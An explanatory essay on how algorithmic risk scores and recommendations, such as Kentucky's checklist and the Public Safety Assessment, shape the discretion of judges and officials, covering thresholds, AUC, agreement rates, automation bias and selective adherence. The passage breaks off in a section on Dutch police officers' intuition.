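# How algorithmic scores and recommendations constrain the decisions of judges and public officials

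## What is an algorithm-informed decision?

An algorithm-informed decision is one that an official formally makes after seeing a computed score, category or recommendation about the case. The official remains accountable for the decision. Courts use algorithmic outputs when deciding whom to release before trial, and welfare offices, child protection agencies, police forces and immigration services use them too.

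Bail is the algorithm-informed decision that researchers know best. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often in only a few minutes, whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first post money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. By then, Kentucky's courts had used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor risk instrument, for five years. Kentucky's version gives a risk level such as low, moderate or high (Stanford Law School, 2019). A judge in this position has the charges, the police account and the risk level, and must decide how much weight to give the risk level.

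### Four arrangements

Systems of this kind differ in how much they leave to the official. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) describes a spectrum of four arrangements. In the first, the official gets no computed information. In the second, the official gets only a prediction, such as "high risk". In the third, the official gets both a prediction and a recommendation, such as "release without money bail". In the fourth, a rule converts the prediction directly into the outcome, and no human decides. Decisions made under the second and third arrangements are algorithm-informed.

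Some of the best-known research leaves out decisions that people make with an algorithm's advice. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that handing bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 per cent with no change in crime. As Albright points out, work like this compares humans deciding alone with algorithms deciding alone, while in practice a human usually makes the final decision.

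A prediction is a claim about what will happen, while a recommendation is a proposal about what to do. Someone has to apply a policy to turn a prediction into a recommendation, and many policies are compatible with the same prediction.

### How a checklist makes a score

Kentucky's earlier bail instrument shows that a risk score can be simple. From 18 March 2011 until mid-2013, the state used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a fixed list of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pretrial officer, an administrative employee of the court, interviewed the defendant and added up the points. Most questions concerned criminal history. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, far more than any other item. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

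For example, a defendant might get 2 points for having a job but no verified local address, 7 for a case already pending, 2 for prior misdemeanour convictions and 2 for a history of drug abuse. The total is 13, which is moderate risk. If the new charge is a serious felony (class A, B or C), the defendant gets one more point, and the total of 14 is high risk.

Some of these points depended on the officer's checks. Albright notes that an address counted as verified only if at least five people whom the officer reached through the defendant's phone could confirm it. The weights were estimates, and the state had just revised them. Under the version in force until 17 March 2011, a pending case added 5 points and a missing address added 1, and the same felony defendant would have scored 10 or 11, which was moderate rather than high.

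Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The officer might also tell the judge the defendant's risk level, but never the point total. The risk level was the same for a defendant with 6 points as for one with 13, but different for one with 14.

Kentucky's judges had only a prediction until 8 June 2011, when a state law added a recommendation to release all low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how defendants were scored. It also made the risk level a mandatory part of the call. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". They became markedly more lenient after the law, although they had probably already been hearing the risk levels in most cases.

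The legislature could have set the cut-off at any score. It chose to recommend release without money bail for scores below 14, which covered about 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. Both cut-offs rest on the same predictions, but the higher one meant recommending that judges drop money bail for far more people.

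### Thresholds, errors and accuracy

A threshold is the score at which a case changes category or treatment. Wherever it is set, some people will be misclassified. A false positive is a defendant labelled high risk who would have come to court and avoided arrest if released. A false negative is a defendant not labelled high risk who then misses court or is arrested again. Lowering the threshold for "high risk" reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite.

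In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 35 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. The answer depends on how many needless detentions a court will accept to prevent one offence, which data cannot settle. Courts also see mistaken releases much more easily than mistaken detentions. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant fails to appear, but, as McKay observes, nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have appeared.

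The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of an instrument. If fewer than 5 per cent of defendants reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is useless, yet it is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on any one threshold. The AUC is the probability that the instrument gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended than to a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

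Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review that found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA. Values for sentencing instruments are similar, from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. So if we compare a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the instrument ranks them in the wrong order roughly three times out of ten. The scores are therefore informative about a large group of defendants but rather weak evidence about any one of them.

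A respectable AUC also does not show that an instrument's probabilities are accurate. An instrument is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the people to whom it assigns a 10 per cent risk go on to offend. Very few validation studies report calibration, although a judge who is told that someone is "high risk" would presumably want to know how likely that person is to offend.

### The PSA and the framework around it

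Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013. Arizona, New Jersey and Utah also use the PSA statewide. *Implementing the PSA*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that helps courts use the instrument, also lists many counties, some of which adopted it as late as 2026. The PSA's nine factors cover age, the current charge and the criminal record, so it omits the questions about address and income that were in Kentucky's checklist. The PSA uses these factors to make three separate predictions: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

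| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
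| Missed court in past two years | 2 (4 if twice or more) | 1 (2 if twice or more) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The instrument converts each of the first two totals to a scale from 1 to 6. For violent arrest, a total of 4 or more raises a "violence flag".

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for a non-violent offence. The person has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction that led to a short jail sentence, and one missed court date last year. The failure-to-appear total is 4 points: 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. This converts to a score of 4. The new-arrest total is 9 points: 2 for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 1 for the missed date and 2 for the jail sentence. This converts to 6, the top score. The violence total is 2 points, which is too low for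 a flag.

Any court using these scoring rules would get the same scores, but each jurisdiction writes its own Decision Making Framework, the second component, which turns the scores into a recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework in its account of a PSA trial in Utah. The judge gets the scores and the recommendation on one printout or file, together with the values of the nine factors and the events in the criminal record behind them. In Utah the judge makes this first decision from paper files alone, without a hearing or arguments from either side.

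New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) is a written example of such a policy. In the first step, some charges determine the recommendation whatever the PSA total. For murder, it is "No Release Recommended". Next, a score of 6 on either scale provisionally gives the same recommendation. Our 21-year-old has a 6 because of the old jail sentence. Without it, the total would be 7 points, which convert to a score of 5. In the last step, if the charge is too minor for the law to allow detention, the recommendation changes to release with a phone call and a meeting every fortnight.

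Other places use the same prediction differently. In New Jersey, a violence flag combined with a current violent charge leads provisionally to "No Release Recommended". Arizona Courts respond to the flag with "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended", and the City of New Orleans moves the defendant up one level on a five-level risk scale. These are three policy choices, and none is the correct reading of the flag.

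The PSA's sponsors now discourage some of these policies. In 2018 they replaced the Decision Making Framework with a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to levels of supervision and applies only after a judge has decided to release the defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop recommendations of detention or money bail, along with automatic increases for serious charges, which it says can undermine the tool's research basis. It also advises against colouring the high-risk boxes orange or red. New Jersey's November 2024 framework still recommends against release in some cases and moves defendants up a level for certain charges.

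New Jersey's position on the charges has some merit, though. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low on the PSA. Many jurisdictions add guidance for such cases.

Whatever the threshold, a risk score also leaves out the effect of bail, because it estimates only what happens if the court does not intervene. Imai and colleagues distinguish between defendants who would be rearrested unless given cash bail and those who would be rearrested either way. Even a perfect risk score would put both groups in the top category, though bail prevents crime only in the first group. A framework that pairs every high score with stricter conditions therefore rests on the assumption that the conditions work.

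### From checklists to drafted decisions

Most risk instruments in use are older statistical tools like these two, even though the public debate is about artificial intelligence. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, and are rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use for predicting crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, a commercial instrument, suggest that it works much like a linear regression, although Albright describes it as a black-box machine-learning model. Some doubt remains because its maker publishes little about it.

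Newer systems produce text. In 2024, the British Home Office piloted a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, and estimated that it could save caseworkers 23 minutes per case. A second tool finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country. Both were in use by April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool for unemployment appeals in March 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The tool reviews the hearing material, checks the law and drafts a ruling for a human to sign off. The human review can take 10 to 30 minutes, an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent.

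A drafted ruling is a recommendation with the reasons already written. A summary is harder to place on Albright's spectrum because it makes no prediction or proposal, yet it affects which facts the official notices. It also has no published weights to check. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study conducted with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes across a case but could not correctly pick out which case notes bore on the family's goals, and did worse on complex cases.

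### The officials and their discretion

Judges, caseworkers and police officers handle individual cases with some discretion, which is the freedom the rules leave them to choose between lawful decisions. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such people street-level bureaucrats. *Street-Level AI* (2025) borrows his phrase and asks whether language models are ready to make the same judgements.

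One argument for letting judges and other officials depart from a score is that they can observe things that the instrument's data leave out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the instrument's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. A judge who departs from the score may be acting on U or on ε, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which.

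## What would it mean for an output to constrain an official's autonomy?

An official's autonomy is the ability to form a view of a case and act on it within the law. *Administrative Law and Bureaucratic Autonomy* calls this "bounded autonomy" because law and politics always limit it. An output may narrow it further, but an official's agreement with the output doesn't show that it did. A judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant may have planned to do so anyway, may have learned something from the output, or may have had no time to think. Whether the output constrained the judge depends on which of these happened.

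### Authority, discretion, judgement and influence

People who say that an algorithm "really" makes the decision may mean several things. Formal authority is the legal power to decide, which an advisory output does not change. Effective discretion is the room an official has in practice, given the available time, information, incentives and software. Independent judgement is the official's own assessment of the case. Influence is a broader idea, since an output influences a decision whenever the official would have decided differently without seeing it.

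Effective discretion and independent judgement don't always occur together. A judge who has time to consider a case and faces no penalty for disagreeing with the risk level has plenty of effective discretion, but she exercises no independent judgement if she just copies that level into her order. An inspector may judge for himself that a recommended fine is wrong and still impose it because his supervisor won't approve a change.

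Hupe (2013) found in *Dimensions of Discretion* that the word "discretion" means different things in law and in other disciplines. In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) distinguish the discretion that rules grant, the discretion officials use, and the discretion officials think they have. The last matters because an official who wrongly believes that overrides are forbidden will probably never make one.

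### When influence is a constraint

Suppose a judge is about to release a defendant when she notices on the PSA printout that he missed court twice last year. She hadn't known this, and because of it she sets stricter conditions for his release. The output influenced her, but she can check the record, ask the defendant about it and decide how much it matters. If anything, she is now better able to act on her own view of the case.

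A bare score is a harder case because the judge can't weigh the reasons behind it. But people sensibly rely on weather forecasts they couldn't produce themselves, and a judge with good grounds for thinking a score accurate can likewise rely on it without giving up her judgement.

A caseworker may have ten minutes to deal with a drafted refusal when the file takes an hour to read. She is free to reject the draft, but she doesn't have time to check whether it is right. If she had only ten minutes per case before the tool arrived, the constraint is her caseload, not the draft. But if the agency cut her time because the tool now writes the drafts, the tool is part of the cause of the constraint.

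Another official has plenty of time and has concluded that the recommendation is wrong. She can accept it with one click but must write a justification to reject it. She can still form her own judgement, but acting on it takes extra work that has nothing to do with the merits of the case. A duty to explain every decision would not favour agreement in this way.

The hardest case is a judge who used to consider a defendant's job and children as well as the danger of releasing him, but who thinks mostly about risk after a year of seeing risk scores. Nobody has stopped her from considering the children, and she would say that nothing has changed. Colleagues and prosecutors also shift judges' priorities, so it would be odd to call every such shift a constraint. It seems to matter whether she would accept the change if someone pointed it out. If she would, the change is in effect persuasion. If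 she would be dismayed, she has lost some of her independent judgement, even though she still has full discretion over the decision.

An output constrains an official's autonomy when it leaves the official less able to form a judgement of the case, or to act on that judgement, than they would be without it. A rough test is whether the official would stand by the decision after properly checking the output and learning how it affected the decision. This definition leaves open whether the constraint is bad, since some of the discretion that officials have lost to computers was not worth keeping.

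### Does technology curtail discretion or enable it?

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once decided each student grant personally. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They gave some women smaller grants on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

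The department began to use computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step requires staff to standardise the steps before it. If the computer prints the decision from a template, someone must define the categories of decision and then specify what information officials collect. By the early 1980s, officers were formally responsible for assessing applications but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, most staff only typed forms into the computer, which made the decisions without them.

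Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy and the one in which staff press buttons a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the last stage, staff no longer handle individual cases, apart from complaints and appeals. Discretion passes to the people who design the system, because they decide how to translate vague legal terms into software. For example, the administrative court later rejected the way the designers of the grants system had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm.

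Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, calls the claim that technology reduces or removes frontline discretion the "curtailment thesis". The thesis is persuasive because it doesn't depend on officials being lazy or gullible. Their discretion shrinks because the system needs standard inputs, even before anyone forbids them to override it, and eventually the law changes to suit the system. Dutch prosecutors used to be able to reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that began in 1990. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, show how widespread automated decisions are in the Netherlands. They report that a computer decided 77 per cent of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people submit each year.

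Some people defend curtailing officials' autonomy. Bovens and Zouridis point out, for example, that an expert system will not look out of the window to see whether the applicant came by car.

Buffat's "enablement thesis" holds that technology gives frontline workers and citizens additional resources for action. The best argument for it is that discretion is of little use to someone who lacks information. A caseworker with two hundred unread files formally has wide discretion, but she can't tell which cases deserve unusual treatment. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, give the example of SALER, a system that warns civil servants in Valencia about possible irregularities in public contracts. The civil servants treat an alert as a starting point and decide for themselves what it means. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that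 AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation rather than simply restricting or enhancing it. Their argument is mainly conceptual, though, and they chose their cases to illustrate it.

Both theses can be true of the same tool, because an agency can gain capacity while its caseworkers lose discretion. *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) defines discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, so software can exercise it too. The paper argues that such "artificial discretion" can handle more cases, cut costs and improve quality, but that it raises serious concerns about equity, manageability and political feasibility. An agency could gain all three benefits without giving its caseworkers any say. *Digital Discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018), a review of 44 articles, suggests that these technologies can strengthen ethical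 and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

Officials also adapt. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that in complex areas of law, officials can still steer the result by choosing what to enter into the system. They also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that technology conceals frontline discretion rather than moving it elsewhere. In *Automating street‐level discretion*, Northcott (2025) reviewed the literature and likewise found that frontline workers resist standardisation in various ways.

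The Dutch findings may not apply to bail. Benefit and tax law consists largely of if-then rules, which are easy to program, while a bail judge has to apply open standards such as danger to the public. Zouridis and colleagues explicitly make no claims about courts, police or social work. Putri and Syahrina (2026) compared sectors in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, using 21 studies from 2020 to 2025. They found that discretion was curtailed most in employment services and changed least in policing. But their sample included only one study of policing and one of courts, so it provides little evidence about either.

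De Boer and Raaphorst tested the curtailment thesis in a survey of inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority. Some inspectors used a system called INSPECT, which took their observations and produced a verdict, including any fine. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. Of the 549 inspectors who completed the survey in autumn 2018, 82 used the system.

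Inspectors who used the INSPECT software felt slightly less free than their colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the correlation of −0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in perceived discretion. Users also described their enforcement as somewhat stricter about rules. The loss of perceived discretion did not explain this difference, so the system may have changed how inspectors worked without making them feel constrained. The evidence is fairly weak because inspectors were not randomly assigned to use INSPECT, and the only question about discretion asked whether the agency's "intervention policy" felt like a harness, without mentioning the software.

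### What an agreement rate can show

Officials' feelings about whether an output constrains them are an uncertain guide. A high rate of agreement with the output does not prove constraint on its own either, because officials might have made the same decisions without it.

The missing figure is how often they would have agreed anyway. Suppose a system computes a recommendation in every case but shows it in only half of them, chosen at random. Let A0 be the agreement rate when officials can't see the output and A1 the rate when they can. Then:

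Influence = A1 − A0

Net share of disagreements removed = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

Take two invented offices that make yes-or-no decisions. Both report 95 per cent agreement with the recommendations they see.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with output hidden (A0) | 94% | 60% |
| Agreement with output shown (A1) | 95% | 95% |
| Influence | 1 percentage point | 35 percentage points |
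| Net share of disagreements removed | 17% | 87.5% |

In a thousand cases, the output reduces disagreements from 60 to 50 in the North office and from 400 to 50 in the South office. Anyone who saw only the 95 per cent agreement rate would think the two offices depended equally on their software.

A0 also depends on where policymakers set the threshold for the recommendation. When a recommendation matches existing practice, A0 is already high and the recommendation can change few decisions. Kentucky's 2011 recommendation went far beyond existing practice, so it could change many more.

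The formula gives only the net effect, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If agreement is 80 per cent whether or not officials see the output, the measured influence is zero. Yet the output may have led some officials to agree and an equal number of sceptics to disagree. Up to 20 per cent of decisions could have changed in each direction, or 40 per cent in total. By the same reasoning, the output changed between 35 and 45 per cent of decisions in the South office. In the North office, where the net difference was one point, it changed between 1 and 11 per cent.

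Agreement rates also don't show whether an official's reasons have changed. A caseworker might refuse a claim after reading the medical evidence, or refuse the same claim because the score was low. Both refusals agree with the score, but only in the first case could the caseworker explain the refusal to the claimant. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, point out that little is known about how caseworkers get from the input of a discretionary assessment to its output.

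If officials have used the tool for years before researchers hide it, they may have absorbed its logic. In that case, A0 will be too high and the measured influence too low.

Finally, an output can influence officials without constraining them. The South office's numbers would be identical whether its officials had received excellent new evidence or had faced a form that made disagreement exhausting.

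### How much discretion was there to lose?

An algorithm may take away less of officials' autonomy than it seems to if they already decide by simple rules of their own. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for such rules in the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates decided whether people charged with the more serious misdemeanours could go home on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or had to post money. The data covered 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025.

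For each magistrate, the researchers fitted a small decision tree, a sequence of at most five yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age, previous warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of their decisions.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it excludes the cases that no good simple tree could explain, about 18 per cent of the total. A tree that matches 85 per cent of the remaining cases accounts for only about 70 per cent of all cases.

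The removed cases are also where discretion is most likely to matter. The researchers read the records of 100 of them and attributed every one to "noise", a category that included errors on forms and missing records from other counties, but also details that the magistrate had heard and the database lacked. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence was worse, which is relevant information that a score would leave out.

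Even a perfectly predictable magistrate may have a lot of discretion. She might refuse a personal bond to everyone with several old warrants because she has decided this is the right policy, even though the law would let her decide otherwise. The magistrates' policies also differed. The decision trees for one pair gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

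Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate ruled the same way 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. Both figures come from the same matched sets of cases, so the gap between them suggests that a defendant's chances depend heavily on which magistrate is sitting that day. The gap is better evidence than the paper's description of 55 per cent as close to random guessing. That description is questionable because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, and two who refused at random at that rate would agree 71 per cent of the time.

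A tool that steered all 21 magistrates towards one rule would therefore remove a good deal of discretion, even if each already follows a formula. Many defendants would presumably welcome that. But Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, cautions that AI systems often act like indifferent bureaucrats and can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform.

The loss would also vary among magistrates. The common rule would match what some already do and contradict what others do, so A0 would be high for the first group and low for the second. An average for the whole courthouse would hide this difference, so researchers would need to measure A0 for each magistrate.

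## How do scores and recommendations affect an official's judgement?

A score can affect an official's judgement in at least six ways. Officials may learn something from it, keep their own estimate too close to it because it is the first number they see, or trust it because it comes from a computer. They may also trust it too little after seeing it fail, accept it mainly when it confirms what they already believe, or start to care more about whatever it measures. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which people decide invented cases. The results conflict, partly because researchers have compared different things.

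### Learning from a score, or anchoring on it

Learning is the least worrying of these routes. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of rearrest, and an instrument then labels the defendant high risk. The instrument gives this label to 60 per cent of defendants who are later rearrested and to 30 per cent of the others. Because the label is twice as common among those rearrested, it doubles the odds of rearrest from 1:4 to 2:4, and the judge's estimate should rise to 33 per cent. These invented figures imply an AUC of 0.65, near the bottom of the range for real pretrial instruments.

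If the judge reached her estimate of 20 per cent by reading the criminal record, she should not raise it all the way to 33 per cent, because the instrument uses the same record and she would be counting the old convictions twice.

If officials treat outputs only as information, accurate scores should influence them more than inaccurate ones, and an equally accurate human adviser should influence them just as much. In experiments, people seem to learn too little from algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict reoffending. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessment predicted better than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so they would have done better to copy it. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only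 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even if it is irrelevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring among jurors and professional judges. In one, from 2006, Englich and colleagues had legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and those who rolled a higher number chose longer sentences.

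A risk score carries information, so an official who moves towards it may be learning from it, anchoring on it, or both. A researcher could separate the two by giving some officials a meaningless number, because only anchoring would move them towards it. The effect of a score also depends on when a judge sees it, because writing down her own estimate first gives her a rival anchor that she would lack if the score were at the top of the file.

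### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists know it mainly from aviation and healthcare, where people have long used automatic systems that rarely fail. They suspect it occurs because people overestimate computers and because checking takes effort. An official with this bias might follow a score or recommendation despite contrary evidence in plain view, or never look for such evidence.

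Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than in a human who makes a similar one, an effect known as algorithm aversion. The effect is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites work from the 1990s by Dijkstra and colleagues, whose participants agreed with an argument more readily when it came from an "expert system" than from a human. They did so even after seeing the system err.

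Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of an imaginary secondary school and had to choose which of three teachers to let go after a trial year. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

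The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8. Following the scores meant dismissing the teacher with the 4, but the personnel officer's written evaluations always rated her above at least one colleague, and in one version above both. If people especially defer to computers, more of them should dismiss her when they think an algorithm produced the score.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
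| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed when the low scorer had a Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed when the low scorer had a Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The citizens in the first two studies treated the algorithm and the consultants almost identically. With both samples combined, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm and 10.5 per cent followed the consultants. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly two percentage points less deference to the algorithm to four points more, so a large extra deference is unlikely but a small one is possible. (School boards in the Netherlands include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens do make decisions of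 this kind.)

This is good evidence that people didn't defer to the algorithm more than to human experts, but weaker evidence about automation bias in the wider sense, because people who deferred too much to both would produce the same result. Nobody in the experiments decided without a score, so we also can't tell how much the scores changed their decisions. Still, about four in five of the citizens dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether the score came from an algorithm or a human, so undue deference can't have been common. If anything, they gave surprisingly little weight to a score that was supposedly 95 per cent accurate.

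The contrary evidence in the experiments was also very easy to find, because it was in the same small table as the score. Searching a long file for a reason to doubt the score is harder, and the Dutch results don't show how often a caseworker would bother.

### Did a scandal make the civil servants wary?

The civil servants in the third study were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm and had brought down the government a month earlier. A third of the respondents mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

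If the scandal was the cause, people who knew nothing about government algorithms should have shown less aversion. The researchers checked this with the 498 respondents who said they had been unfamiliar with such algorithms. In this group, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The check only weakly supports the explanation. The gap shrank from 3.8 points to 1.9, but any gap is harder to detect in a smaller group. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests a gap of about five points among the respondents who did know about government algorithms, but chance could easily produce the difference between five points and two. People who follow news about government technology may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

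The researchers changed both the participants and the date, so either could explain the result. A better test would have put the same questions to ordinary citizens in February 2021, or to civil servants a year earlier.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence is following an output more readily when it matches what one already believes, including stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second and third studies by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, a common Moroccan one. The researchers expected participants to follow the low score more often for El Amrani. They also expected an algorithm to make this worse, because people might feel permitted to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supports it.

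For this test, the researchers counted only participants of Dutch descent. Among the 792 citizens in the second study, 12.3 per cent dismissed the low scorer when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The paper describes her as "50% more likely" to lose her job with the Moroccan name, but that figure is the increase in the odds. The probability was about 43 per cent higher, with roughly 47 people dismissing her in one group and 35 in the other.

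The result is fragile. It is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which assumes that any effect must go in the predicted direction, but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered the prediction in advance, which makes a one-sided test defensible, but their next study found an effect in the opposite direction. When they removed participants who had misread the task, the difference fell to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

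The Moroccan name raised dismissals less when the score came from an algorithm (from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent) than when it came from consultants (from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent). The difference between these two increases could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that using an algorithm makes people freer to act on prejudice.

The design also has a problem, because only the teacher with the lowest score was ever given the Moroccan name. A participant who would dismiss El Amrani whatever her score would look like someone who followed the score selectively. The researchers would have needed a version in which El Amrani had a high score, or no score, to tell ordinary discrimination from selective adherence.

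Among the 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, the effect reversed. They dismissed the low scorer in 5.0 per cent of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent when she had a Dutch one, a significant difference in a two-sided test. It appeared with the consultants' scores too, so wariness of algorithms can't be the whole explanation. Civil servants who had just watched a discrimination scandal may have become more careful about minorities in general, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe. But they may also have wanted to look fair in a survey from a government-linked panel. The check on respondents unfamiliar with algorithms doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it concerned only who had produced the score.

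Green and Chen's experiments give better evidence of selective use by race. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that participants in these experiments predicted reoffending with or without an algorithmic risk assessment. Those who saw the assessment followed it more closely when it rated a black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk. Green and Chen called these patterns "disparate interactions". Comparing these participants with those who saw no score makes it easier to separate the use of the score from existing prejudice. However, the participants were lay people, and they were predicting risk rather than deciding whom to detain.

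A fair score would not correct a prejudice if officials accepted it selectively. Suppose an instrument gives the right number of black and white defendants a high score. Officials who accept the high scores for black defendants but explain them away for white defendants will still treat the two groups unequally, and they will be able to cite the scores as justification.

### Police officers and their intuition

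Beliefs other than stereotypes, such as professional intuition, can also guide officials. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied the intuition of 124 Dutch police officers in spring 2021. The officers read up to three scenarios, a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects in each. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. The researchers already knew from interviews with police which place officers would usually prefer. In the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because cash-machine robbers tend to flee that way.

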